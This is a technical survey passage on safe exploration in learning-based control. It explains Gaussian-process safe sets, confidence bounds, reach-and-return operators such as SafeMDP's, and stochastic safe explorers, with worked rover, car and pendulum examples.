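# Choosing informative exploration targets within a safe set in learning-based control

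## The exploration problem and how a state is judged safe in advance

Learning-based control is the branch of control engineering in which a controller improves its model of a machine, or of the machine's surroundings, from data it gathers while running. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering that data without causing damage. The controller has to choose informative places to measure, but it may go only where it can already show that it will stay safe. Most machines have to be in a place to measure it, so the evidence that a place is safe must come from measurements taken elsewhere.

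*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simulates the Mars Science Laboratory, a rover that can climb slopes of up to 30° and drive about 20 metres before new instructions arrive from Earth. The simulation divides a 120 by 70 metre area of a Martian terrain model into one-metre squares, and the rover can step up, down, left or right on this grid. It starts on fairly flat ground with no map of the heights and takes noisy height readings as it moves. Stepping onto a square too far above the current one may damage the rover. To leave a margin below the 30° it can climb, Turchetta and colleagues set the limit at 25°, which allows a rise of about 47 centimetres per step.

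Most methods in this field run some version of the same loop:

1. Fit a probabilistic model to the measurements so far.
2. Compute from the model the set of states that are safe with high probability.
3. Choose an exploration target in that set, usually a state about which the model is still uncertain.
4. Travel to the target without leaving the set.
5. Measure.
6. Add the measurement to the data and return to step 1.

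The loop ends when no permitted state has an uncertainty above an accuracy tolerance ε that the engineer picks. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, run this loop for a simulated car that has to discover the obstacles around it. In step 3, they also require that the car have a safe way back. This section discusses step 2 first because every later choice depends on it.

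### The constraint and the dynamics

The state of the system (position, speed, heading) is x, the control input is a, and the dynamics f describe how the input changes the state. A separate function q defines safety, and a state satisfies the constraint when q(x) ≥ 0. For a step of the rover, q is 47 centimetres minus the rise to the next square. Either f or q may be unknown, and which one is unknown matters a good deal.

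In the rover problem, f is known, since a command to step left moves the rover one square left, and only q is unknown. Prajapat and colleagues likewise know their car's equations of motion but lack a map of the obstacles. Conversely, an engineer may have an exact map of the walls around a quadrotor but no good model of how it flies with an unfamiliar load. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with unknown dynamics, where even a target that is itself safe can be a bad choice because nobody can predict the path to it.

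The exploration problem also arises without dynamics. When an engineer tunes a controller's gains, x is a list of gains, and any list can be tried next. Safe Bayesian optimisation addresses this setting by searching for the best value of an unknown function without ever trying an unsafe input. Most of the tools described below come from it.

With f known and q unknown, step 2 of the loop is to use noisy values of q at a few states to determine at which other states q is certain to be non-negative.

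### Why smoothness and a safe seed are indispensable

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can certify that an unmeasured state is safe. If the safety function q can jump arbitrarily between states, then for any finite set of measurements and any state outside it, some function fits all the measurements and is negative at that state. Turchetta and colleagues call the task impossible without prior knowledge and give a discontinuous safety function as their example. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about unknown dynamics f, for which safety is ill-posed unless we assume some structure for f.

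The most direct assumption is that q has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that |q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of states x and x′. If L is 2 and q equals 2 at some state, every state within distance 1 of it is safe, and we can conclude this without statistics.

Smoothness can show that a state is safe only by relating it to states already known to be safe, so exploration has to start from a safe seed, a set of states known to be safe beforehand. Turchetta and colleagues note that a single state is enough if some action leads from it back to itself, and Prajapat and colleagues allow a single steady state, such as a parked car. In controller tuning, the seed is a set of gains that already gives a safe experiment, as in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025).

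### The Gaussian process

A Lipschitz constant gives only a worst-case bound. It doesn't determine how to combine noisy measurements or which states remain most uncertain, so nearly all of this work uses a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite list of states have a joint normal distribution. A GP is specified by its prior mean, usually zero, and its kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at x and x′.

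The kernel is where the smoothness goes in. The squared-exponential kernel with unit variance is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the length scale. At a distance of one length scale the correlation is 0.61, at two it is 0.14, and at three it is about 0.01, so a measurement has almost no bearing on states much further away than that. The Matérn family of kernels has an extra parameter ν that controls how rough the functions may be. For the Martian heights Turchetta and colleagues used a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, a length scale of 14.5 metres, a prior standard deviation of 10 metres and measurement noise of 7.5 centimetres.

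Suppose now that the controller has n measurements y₁, …, yₙ, each equal to q at some state plus noise of standard deviation τ. Let kₙ(x) be the vector of kernel values between x and the measured states, Kₙ the matrix of kernel values among the measured states, and I the identity matrix. With a zero prior mean, the GP after these measurements has mean and variance

μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + τ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

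The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values, with more weight on states that correlate strongly with x. The variance starts at its prior value, and each measurement reduces it. The measured values y appear only in the formula for the mean. The variance therefore depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values, so a controller can calculate in advance how much a planned measurement would reduce it.

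We can read this model as saying either that q is a random draw from the GP, or that q is a single fixed function, smooth in a certain sense, and the GP is a tool for calculation. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analysed both cases in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, and most methods here descend from their optimisation algorithm. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, take the second view and describe the GP prior as "only an aid to algorithm design". Safety guarantees mostly rest on the second reading too, which seems right because real terrain, such as a Martian hillside, is fixed rather than randomly drawn.

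"Smooth in a certain sense" means that q has a bounded norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. Roughly, this space contains all sums of scaled copies of the kernel centred on different states, and the limits of such sums. The norm ‖q‖ₖ is small for a gentle function of moderate height and large for one that swings quickly compared with the kernel's length scale. The standard assumption is that ‖q‖ₖ ≤ B for a known B.

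The norm bound B limits both the size of q and how quickly it can change. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, |q(x)| is at most B for every x. Chowdhury and Gopalan point out that, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |q(x) − q(x′)| is at most B times the distance between k(x, ·) and k(x′, ·) in the RKHS. For the squared-exponential kernel, that distance is at most ‖x − x′‖/ℓ, so q has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. The RKHS assumption is therefore stronger than the Lipschitz assumption, and a method that has B does not need a separate L. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* builds its safe set from the continuity that the norm bound implies.

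### From a confidence interval to two safe sets

The GP gives a mean and a standard deviation at every state. To turn these into a judgement, put an interval around the mean:

lₙ(x) = μₙ(x) − b·σₙ(x),  uₙ(x) = μₙ(x) + b·σₙ(x).

The number b is the confidence multiplier. Some papers write it as β and others as √β, so "β = 3" may mean 3 standard deviations or about 1.73. If b is large enough, then with high probability q(x) lies between the two bounds at every state.

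The intervals define two sets. The pessimistic safe set contains the states with lₙ(x) ≥ 0, where even the low end of the interval satisfies the constraint. The system may enter only these states. The optimistic safe set contains the states with uₙ(x) ≥ 0, and every state outside it is unsafe with high probability. When the intervals contain the true constraint values, the true safe set lies between the two. States in the optimistic set but outside the pessimistic one are undecided, and exploration consists of moving the two boundaries towards each other. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses the same pair of sets in environments with random outcomes, but its inequalities are reversed because low safety values are safe.

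Most algorithms also keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that any round has produced at each state. A state that enters the pessimistic set then stays in it, so a vehicle can keep relying on that state for its return route. Keeping these bounds is valid only if the intervals from all rounds hold simultaneously, which affects how large b must be.

A known Lipschitz constant can enlarge the pessimistic set. Prajapat and colleagues add every state x for which there is some state z with

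lₙ(z) − L‖x − z‖ ≥ 0.

The proof is that q(x) is at least q(z) − L‖x − z‖ and q(z) is at least lₙ(z), so q(x) is at least lₙ(z) − L‖x − z‖. Choosing z = x shows that the new set contains the old one. The optimistic set stays as it is, because a tight optimistic set lets exploration finish sooner.

Turchetta and colleagues extend the safe set using only the Lipschitz step in their theory, but in the rover experiment they read safety directly from the GP intervals. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) drop the Lipschitz constant L because it is hard to tune. A Lipschitz-based method certifies unsafe states if L is too small and adds almost no states if it is too large. Their safe set instead consists of the seed and all states with a non-negative lower bound.

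### A one-dimensional example

Let the state be a point on a line, modeled by a GP with zero prior mean, unit variance and a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1. The noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the confidence multiplier is 2. Before any measurement, the interval at every state runs from −2 to 2, so the pessimistic set is empty and the optimistic set is the whole line. No state can be certified safe from the model alone, so the first measurement has to come from the seed. Suppose an engineer has judged x = 0 to be safe.

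The controller measures there and reads 2. With one data point the matrix formulas shrink to

μ₁(x) = 2k/1.01,  σ₁²(x) = 1 − k²/1.01,  where k = exp(−x²/2).

| x | mean | standard deviation | lower bound | upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 2.70 |
| 0.82 | 1.41 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 2.82 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 | 2.25 |
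| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 | 2.02 |

The lower bound reaches zero where k² ≈ 0.508, at |x| ≈ 0.82, so one reading is enough to certify the interval from about −0.82 to 0.82. The upper bound never falls below 2, so the reading rules out no states and the optimistic set is still the whole line.

At x = 1, the GP's mean prediction is 1.20, well above the safety threshold, and the state has only about a 7 per cent chance of being unsafe under the model. It is still excluded because a multiplier of 2 requires a lower chance than that. With a multiplier of 3, the certified interval would shrink to ±0.60. With a multiplier of 2 but a reading of 1 instead of 2, it would be ±0.46. The pessimistic set therefore depends on both where the measurements are taken and how far above the threshold they are.

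A Lipschitz constant of 2 would widen the stretch from ±0.82 to about ±0.95, and a constant of 1 would more than double it, to about ±1.8. The added width can be relied on only if the assumed constant holds.

### Entropy, information and information capacity

The size of the confidence multiplier depends on how much information the measurements could have given the controller. Information is defined using entropy, which measures uncertainty about a quantity. If the quantity has finitely many possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is −Σ p ln p. For example, a fair coin flip has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A normal distribution with variance s² has an entropy of ½ ln(2πe·s²), which depends only on the variance.

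Mutual information, or information gain, is the expected fall in the entropy of one quantity after someone observes another. The quantity has to be named. Information about the value of q is one thing, and information about whether q is positive at some particular state is another. For the whole function q and a set of noisy measurements y, Srinivas and colleagues give

I(y; q) = ½ ln det(I + τ⁻²K),

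where K is again the matrix of kernel values among the measured states. Prajapat and colleagues write the same quantity as a sum with one term per measurement:

I(y; q) = ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + σᵢ₋₁²(xᵢ)/τ²).

Each term depends on the ratio of the model's variance at the new state, just before the measurement, to the noise variance. In the example, the first measurement gives ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.31 nats of information. A second at the same state would give only 0.34 nats, because little variance is left there.

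The information capacity γₙ is the largest value of I(y; q) over all choices of n states. It depends on the kernel and the domain, but not on the measured values. Repeated or nearby measurements provide overlapping information, so γₙ grows more slowly than n for the usual kernels. In d dimensions, the bound derived by Srinivas and colleagues grows like (ln n)^(d+1) for the squared-exponential kernel and like n^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) ln n for the Matérn kernel. For the rover's two-dimensional map and ν = 5/2, the Matérn bound grows like about n^0.55 ln n. Turchetta and colleagues note that a safety function that may change quickly from state to state has a larger capacity, and exploring it safely takes more measurements.

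### How large the confidence multiplier has to be

Chowdhury and Gopalan derived the multiplier that most later work cites:

b = B + R·√(2(γₙ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here n is the round about to start, after n − 1 measurements. The interval then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at all states and in all rounds at once.

B accounts for the error that remains even without noise, because the posterior mean falls back towards zero between measurements, where a function with a large norm can be far from zero. R is the size of the noise. The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Any zero-mean noise confined to the range from −R to R qualifies. The capacity γₙ₋₁ is needed because the controller picks each state using earlier readings, which gives noise more ways to distort its estimates as data accumulate.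 The last term, ln(1/δ), grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Cutting δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises it only from 3.0 to 6.9.

Prajapat and colleagues use a looser variant with 4 in place of √2, and *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses the formula unchanged. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives its own intervals for noise that isn't sub-Gaussian.

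The noise factor in the formula must match the number added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. Chowdhury and Gopalan's noise inequality adds a number close to 1, while the posterior formulas above add τ². Rescaling the kernel to match turns the factor R into R/τ, which is 1 for normal noise. The factor doesn't shrink with the noise because, at a freshly measured state, the noise alone moves the mean by about one posterior standard deviation, however small the noise is. Prajapat and colleagues use R with τ² on the diagonal, which makes their stated interval too narrow as a guarantee when the noise is small. In the example, if q(0) is 2, then B must be at least 2. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the rescaled multiplier is 2 + √(2(2.31 + 1 + 3.00)) ≈ 5.5, and the certified stretch shrinks from ±0.82 to ±0.33.

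That is still a great improvement on the earlier multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues, which Turchetta and colleagues used in their safety theorem. For a fixed function of bounded norm, the earlier multiplier was √(2B² + 300γₙ₋₁ ln³(n/δ)), or about 186 in the example. The interval at x = 0 would then reach 18.5 either side of the mean, and the controller could not certify even the state where it measured 2.

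If q were a draw from the GP, the multiplier on the posterior standard deviation would depend on the number of states instead. For that case, Srinivas and colleagues use √(2 ln(Nn²π²/6δ)), where N is the number of states and n is the measurement number. On a map of 8,400 squares with δ = 0.05, the multiplier starts at 5.0 and reaches 7.1 by the 525th measurement.

Researchers choose β differently in practice. Turchetta and colleagues ran the rover with β = 2, a multiplier of 1.41, and said that this aims at safety in each round separately, not over the whole run. Prajapat and colleagues simulated with β = 3, a multiplier of 1.73. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* cites earlier work in support of a fixed value. Under the GP, a state at the very edge of the pessimistic set has an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe with a multiplier of 1.41, 4 per cent with 1.73, and 2 per cent with 2. The chance is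 much lower well inside the set, but informative targets tend to lie near the edge.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes confidence bounds as the most popular way to find the safe set, but adds that the derived multipliers are often conservative and depend on choosing the right norm bound and kernel. The norm bound, B, can't be measured directly. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* supplements the theoretical schedule with a check against data, increasing the standard deviation until a nominal 95 per cent interval covers at least 95 per cent of held-out measurements. This catches a model that is overconfident on average, but held-out data from explored states are weaker evidence about the unexplored states just past the boundary.

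## Targets that can be reached and left safely

A state in the pessimistic safe set satisfies the constraint, but a vehicle may be unable to reach it or leave it safely. A rover may have to drive through unsafe states to get to its target. It may also get stuck there. The floor of a crater can be flat and the drive down harmless, yet every way out may be too steep to climb. Speed can also prevent a vehicle from staying within the safe set. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the certified stretch of road ends 6 metres ahead, the car will overrun it even though its current position is safe.

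An exploration target must be safe itself, and the system must be able to reach it and return from it safely. When the dynamics are known, a controller can check this before the system moves.

### Ergodicity and the way home

Many exploration algorithms in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, favour the states they have visited least. Their guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning that some course of action leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that few physical systems have this property. A crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and a skier who descends into a valley with no lift cannot ski back up.

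They work with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that lists a system's states, the actions open in each state, and the probability of each next state. Instead of assuming that the MDP is ergodic, they restrict the explorer to behaviour that keeps a way home open. Imagine that an operator recalls the robot at a random time T. An exploration policy (a rule for choosing actions) is safe at level p if some return policy satisfies

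E[ Pr(the return policy leads from x(T) to the home state) ] ≥ p.

The expectation averages over both the robot's possible positions at time T and the controller's uncertainty about the dynamics. In the terrain problems, the dynamics are uncertain because the heights are unknown. If a step up is too high, the robot fails to climb it and stays where it was, so an unmapped square may block the way back.

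Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to several simpler definitions of safety. One definition requires the robot to stay within a list of safe states, but when outcomes are random, safety also depends on how often the robot takes a risk. If each crossing of an icy bridge has a 10 per cent chance of ending in the river, two crossings meet a required safety probability of 0.8 and three do not, so the bridge cannot be listed as either safe or unsafe. Requiring a way back in every map the controller considers possible is also insufficient, because the way back may differ from map to map and the robot has to pick one.

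Planning on the average of the possible maps also fails. Suppose the only way back is equally likely to be open or permanently blocked. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually, when in fact it has a 50% chance of never getting home.

Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel instead plan with the averaged model and subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. If a move either always works or never works, and r is the probability that it always works, the penalty is 2r(1 − r).

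In one of their small test worlds, the way back has a 0.8 chance of being open, and the penalty is 0.32 per attempt. Under the averaged model, the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the computed chance of return is 1 − 0.32 × 1.25 = 0.6. This underestimates the true chance of 0.8, which is a safe error, but the robot will take this route only if the operator accepts a chance of return of 0.6 or lower.

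They also simulated a rover on a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares, with climbs limited to 5° and descents to 45°. A level of 1 was impossible here because, with normally distributed heights, there is always some chance of a blocked return. An ordinary explorer with no safety condition soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the entropy of its height map by 3,214 in 15,000 steps. The safe explorer reduced it by 35,975 at a level of 0.70, 12,660 at 0.90 and 7,680 at 0.98, so even the strictest of these levels more than doubled the reduction. A 0.98 constraint on the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as no constraint.

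The algorithm replans after every step, and Turchetta and colleagues note that its guarantee covers each step separately, not the whole run. At a level of 0.98, the total risk of getting stuck over thousands of steps can therefore be far higher than 2 per cent. Planning is also slow, taking roughly 5 to 11 seconds per step on this 50 by 100 grid.

### SafeMDP's three operators

Turchetta and colleagues made the return condition easier to check by confining all the uncertainty to the safety function. Every action in their algorithm, SafeMDP, has one known outcome, so finding a way back means finding a path in a graph. The icy bridge is no longer a problem either, because a state's safety doesn't depend on how often the robot visits it. A set of permitted states is therefore enough to define safe behaviour.

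Let S be a set of states that the robot can already move around in safely and where it knows q to within the accuracy tolerance ε. Three operators describe how S can grow:

- Safe(S) contains S and every state x for which some z in S satisfies q(z) − ε − L·d(x, z) > 0, where d is the distance between the two states.
- Reach(S) contains S and every state to which a single action leads from S.
- Return(C, S) contains S and every state in C from which some path leads to S without leaving C. To compute it, start with S, add the states in C that are one action away from it, and repeat with the enlarged set until nothing new appears.

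The robot may enter only the states that pass all three tests:

R(S) = Safe(S) ∩ Reach(S) ∩ Return(Safe(S), S).

These operators use the true value q(z) because they define the best that any algorithm could do. When SafeMDP runs, it replaces q(z) − ε with the lower confidence bound at z.

A made-up map of five places illustrates the operators. The robot starts at A, the safe seed. Two-way roads join A to B, B to D, and D to E. A one-way road leads from B to C, which has no exit. The robot can also wait at any place.

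The straight-line distance from B to each of A, C and E is 1 kilometre. C and E are more than 1.4 kilometres from A, and D is more than 2 kilometres from both A and B. The safety function is 1.3 at A, 1.5 at B, 1 at C and E, and −0.5 at D, so only D is unsafe. Let L be 1 per kilometre and ε be 0.1.

The safe operator starts from S = {A} and certifies everything within 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2 kilometres of A, which adds B. The road between A and B runs both ways, so B passes the other two tests and S becomes {A, B}. The robot drives to B and takes a measurement there, which certifies everything within 1.4 kilometres of B, including C and E. The second round gives the following result.

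| Place | In Safe(S) | In Reach(S) | In Return(Safe(S), S) | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C, the dead end | yes | yes | no | no |
| D, unsafe | no | yes | no | no |
| E, beyond D | yes | no | no | no |

The permitted set is still {A, B}, so exploration ends. Without the return operator, the robot could enter C but not leave it. E is close enough to B for smoothness to certify it as safe, but the robot can only reach it through D. If a one-way path led from E down to B, E would also pass the return test, and only the reach test would exclude it.

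The reach operator covers one action, while the return operator allows a path of any length. This difference matters when one-way roads form a loop, such as from A to F, F to G, and G back to A. If return had to take a single action, F would fail the return test and G would fail the reach test, so the robot could never enter the loop. With longer returns, F passes once the safe operator has certified both F and G, and G is added in the next round.

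Turchetta and colleagues prove that a safe path exists between any two permitted states, provided that one exists between any two states in the safe seed. SafeMDP finds the shortest such path with Dijkstra's algorithm. The path can still be long, because the next target, the most uncertain expander, may lie on the far side of the explored region.

### The rover experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on the 120 by 70 metre Martian area described earlier, at the same latitude and longitude that Moldovan and Abbeel used. The rover starts near the middle of the top edge. It cannot climb the hill to its right, and it can enter but not leave the crater in the bottom right corner. Ideally, it would explore the level ground around its start and avoid both.

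Whether a step is safe depends on its direction. The 25° limit applies only to climbs, so the rover can step down into the crater but may not be allowed to step back up. SafeMDP handles this by treating each action as an extra state that the rover passes through on its way to the next square. The rise between two squares is the difference in their heights, so the GP for the heights also gives a confidence interval for the rise of every step.

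Each run used an accuracy tolerance of 15 centimetres and ended after 525 iterations or when the rover first attempted an unsafe step. Each of the four baselines left out part of the method.

| Explorer | What it leaves out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | nothing | explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe step |
| No expanders | the preference for states that could enlarge the safe set | stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
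| No return requirement | the check for a way back | soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety constraint | the check on climbs | crossed the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe step |
| Random | all planning | attempted an unsafe step after exploring for a while |

The explorer without a safety constraint still checked for a way back. But in the dynamics model, Mars is flat and the rover can step from any square to its neighbours, so without a limit on climbs, the rover appeared able to return from every square. A return check is useful only when the path back must stay within certified states.

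SafeMDP left some safe steps near the crater unexplored because the GP would have needed more data to certify them. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the GP's parameters to get both safety and good coverage on a one-metre grid. Because of this tuning, and because they used a confidence multiplier far below the one in their theorem, the experiment is weak evidence for the safety guarantee. It is much stronger evidence that a rover needs both checks, since explorers that lacked either one failed on the same terrain.

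### Reachable and returnable sets in continuous time

The state of a car or drone changes continuously and includes its speed, and searching a grid fine enough to describe this motion would take a lot of computation. Prajapat and colleagues therefore define reachability and returnability in terms of whole trajectories.

They begin with a home set H and a time horizon T. For any set S of permitted states, a state z belongs to the reachable returnable set R_T(H, S) if some input signal produces a trajectory x(t) such that

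- x(0) is in H,
- x(t) is in S at every time t from 0 to T,
- x(t′) = z at some time t′ from 0 to T,
- x(T) is in H.

To explore safely, the controller takes S to be the pessimistic safe set. It looks for one trajectory of this kind that passes through a sufficiently uncertain state z, so it never has to compute the whole reachable returnable set. The car drives to the trajectory's starting point, follows it to z, measures, and continues along it to the home set.

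Prajapat and colleagues require the home set to lie inside the pessimistic safe set and to be control-invariant, which means that some feedback rule can keep the car in the home set indefinitely once it arrives. The car must also be able to travel between any two home states within a fixed time without leaving the pessimistic set. A single parking spot meets all these conditions.

The home set may grow as the pessimistic set grows, for example by adding new places where the car can stand still. This can let the car go much farther. If T is 8 seconds, a car on a straight road that can accelerate and brake at 2 metres per second squared can go at most 8 metres out when it has to return to its starting point and stop there. It can cover 32 metres when it may stop anywhere on the certified road.

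A longer horizon also enlarges the reachable returnable set. In the example, doubling T to 16 seconds raises the two distances to 32 and 128 metres. However, each round may take longer, and the controller has to plan a longer trajectory. A state whose safe return takes 17 seconds would still be excluded.

### A pendulum that turns only one way

Prajapat and colleagues want the system to explore everything it could safely reach and return from. Noise makes this impossible to do exactly, so they allow a margin of ε. If a state has a route out and back, within the horizon, along which q is at least ε everywhere, the controller should have certified such a route by the end of exploration.

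Some systems cannot both reach an informative target and leave it safely, however cautious the controller is. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate only counter-clockwise, with an unsafe region at an unknown location on its circle. The first measurements certify an arc around the starting position as safe. To learn more, the pendulum would have to approach the end of the arc, but it cannot turn back, so if it detects the unsafe region there, it can no longer avoid entering it.

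The loss is greatest when the circle contains no obstacle. Every position is then safe, and the pendulum can return from any of them by completing the turn. But the controller may be unable to prove this, because the way back runs through the rest of the circle, which it has not certified. The one-way loop from A through F and G has the same problem. The pendulum can set off only if measurements at home are enough to certify the whole circle.

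Prajapat and colleagues exclude such systems with a controllability assumption. Each point on the boundary of the reachable returnable set must lie either on the boundary of the pessimistic safe set or on the boundary of what the system could reach and return from within time T if the unknown constraint did not exist. This means the system can go right up to the edge of the certified region unless the horizon or some known limit stops it first. Prajapat and colleagues show that locally controllable systems satisfy the assumption, and they include cars, wheeled robots and drones among these systems.

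For vehicles with momentum and limited brakes, the assumption as written looks too strict. The car from the start of this discussion, travelling at 10 metres per second, passes the point of no return 10 metres before the certified road ends. That point is on the boundary of the reachable returnable set but well inside the pessimistic set. When safety depends only on position, the car can still explore the edge by approaching slowly and measuring there.

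SafeMDP's theorem needs no controllability assumption because it guarantees less. Turchetta and colleagues define complete exploration as covering everything that repeated use of the three operators permits, starting from the seed. If a safe one-way loop can't be certified from its entrance, it is outside that set, so SafeMDP can leave it unexplored and still count as complete.

### When moves have random outcomes

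Both of these methods assume that an action has exactly one outcome. But a rover on sand may slide sideways, and a path home doesn't help much if one slip takes the rover off it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* extends the idea of safe return to moves with random outcomes whose probabilities are known. It says earlier safe exploration methods typically neglect randomness, which is true of SafeMDP but not of Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 method. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) goes further, with a provably safe method for dynamics that are both random and unknown.

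For a finite set of states, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* replaces the return and reach operators. Let S be the current permitted set and C the states certified as satisfying the constraint. The new return operator works as follows:

1. Start with S.
2. Add each state in C that has an action with some chance of landing in the set built so far and no chance of landing outside C.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new appears.
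4. Replace C with the resulting set and start again from step 1, until the set stops shrinking.

Step 4 is needed because a slip can land the robot in a state that is safe but has no way back. In the five-place map, suppose that a robot driving from B to A has a 10 per cent chance of sliding down to place C. Let S be {A} and let the set C contain every place except D. In the first pass, B qualifies because the robot has a 90 per cent chance of reaching A and both possible outcomes are certified. Place C doesn't qualify because it has no exit. In the second pass, the robot is no longer allowed to land at place C, so B drops out and only A is left. SafeMDP's return operator would have permitted B.

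From every surviving state, the robot can keep trying to return home, and no slip takes it outside the surviving set. Because there are finitely many states, it eventually returns with probability 1, but there is no fixed limit on how long this takes.

The arrival operator then keeps the states that the robot can try to reach from S, counting an attempt only if every possible outcome, intended or not, is a state that passed the return test. Because both operators require certainty about where slips can lead, repeated visits add no risk, and a set of permitted states is again enough to define safe behaviour. This avoids Moldovan and Abbeel's icy bridge problem.

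A controller can guarantee a return to safety only if it can list everything that might go wrong. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar* (2023) considers a solar-powered rover whose number of faults over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit. A long enough series of faults can violate any fixed safety threshold, so no policy guarantees a return. The rover instead follows the policy with the highest probability of reaching a safe region.

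The continuous-state version of *Safe Stochastic Explorer* uses normally distributed movement errors, which also have no upper limit, and drops the return requirement. The controller computes an approximate mean and standard deviation of the safety value over the distribution of states where the robot might end up. It permits the move if the resulting confidence interval lies on the safe side of the threshold. To protect the path between two states a distance d apart, it also tightens the threshold by L·d/2, because the safety value can worsen at rate L only up to the midpoint if it has to recover by the end. These checks are meant to keep the robot safe at each moment, but it can still reach a state from which it has no safe way to continue.

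The first experiment tests the finite version, which keeps the return requirement. A simulated robot had to cross a grid with hidden hazards. Each move went as intended 35 per cent of the time and otherwise ended on one of two diagonal squares. In 80 runs over eight maps, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* reached the goal every time without a violation. The baseline was GoOSE, an earlier goal-directed method that does not account for randomness, modified to check its next intended state and replan if that state looked unsafe. It succeeded in 35 per cent of runs and violated the constraint in the other 65 per cent. The gap is too large to be due to chance, although 80 runs without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3.7 per cent.

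The continuous version did worse, in 425 runs per method. Each step was 0.5 units long, and the movement errors had a standard deviation of about 0.32 along each axis, cut off at three standard deviations. Both methods also ran in a relaxed form, which reduced the confidence multiplier by 1% whenever the robot found no target, down to a minimum of 1.45.

| Method | Reached the goal | Violated the constraint | Neither |
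|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Baseline, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| *Safe Stochastic Explorer* | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |

Almost a quarter of the unrelaxed runs ended with neither success nor a violation. Relaxing the multiplier nearly eliminated these runs, which suggests that wide confidence intervals were stopping the robot more often than dead ends were. It also added about three violations per hundred runs. The paper attributes most of the remaining violations to poorly chosen GP parameters. A better treatment of random movement cannot correct a wrong model of the safety function.

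In the last simulations, a robot arm had to push its way between containers that looked identical but differed in weight and balance, without tilting any of them past about 18°. The controller didn't know how a container would react to a push, so it treated the reaction as random movement. Over 55 runs, the baseline succeeded in 36 per cent and violated the constraint in 51 per cent. With an assumed movement variance of 0.000175, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* succeeded in 82 per cent of runs and had two violations. Raising the assumed variance to 0.0002 removed both violations and lowered the success rate to 76 per cent.

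A real robot arm pushed through two arrangements of weighted crisp cans without toppling any, while a controller that moved straight towards the goal knocked cans over in both. With several movable objects, even the finite version no longer guarantees that the arm can return, because a can that shifts during a push may block the way back.

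## Safe sets when the dynamics are still being learned

SafeMDP assumes known dynamics, so it can check that the rover has a route back before it sets off. If the dynamics f are unknown, the controller has to predict the route with a model it is still learning, which is least accurate in states the system has not visited. The controller needs data from further out to certify a larger safe set, but it can't safely collect that data until the safe set has grown.

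Prediction errors also build up along a route. If a car's brakes are weaker than the model predicts, the car is going faster than predicted after one second, and the prediction for the next second starts from the wrong speed.

A rough model and a small safe region get the process started. The three older methods below write the dynamics as

f(x, a) = h(x, a) + g(x, a),

where h is a prior model that the engineer supplies, such as the equation of a pendulum with an estimated mass, and g is its unknown error. A GP fitted to the gap between the observed motion and h's prediction gives a confidence interval for g. A set counts as safe if the system can stay in it for every g within the interval. As data accumulate, the interval narrows and the safe set can grow. The constraint itself is usually known here, as for the quadrotor with an unfamiliar load.

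### Level sets of a Lyapunov function

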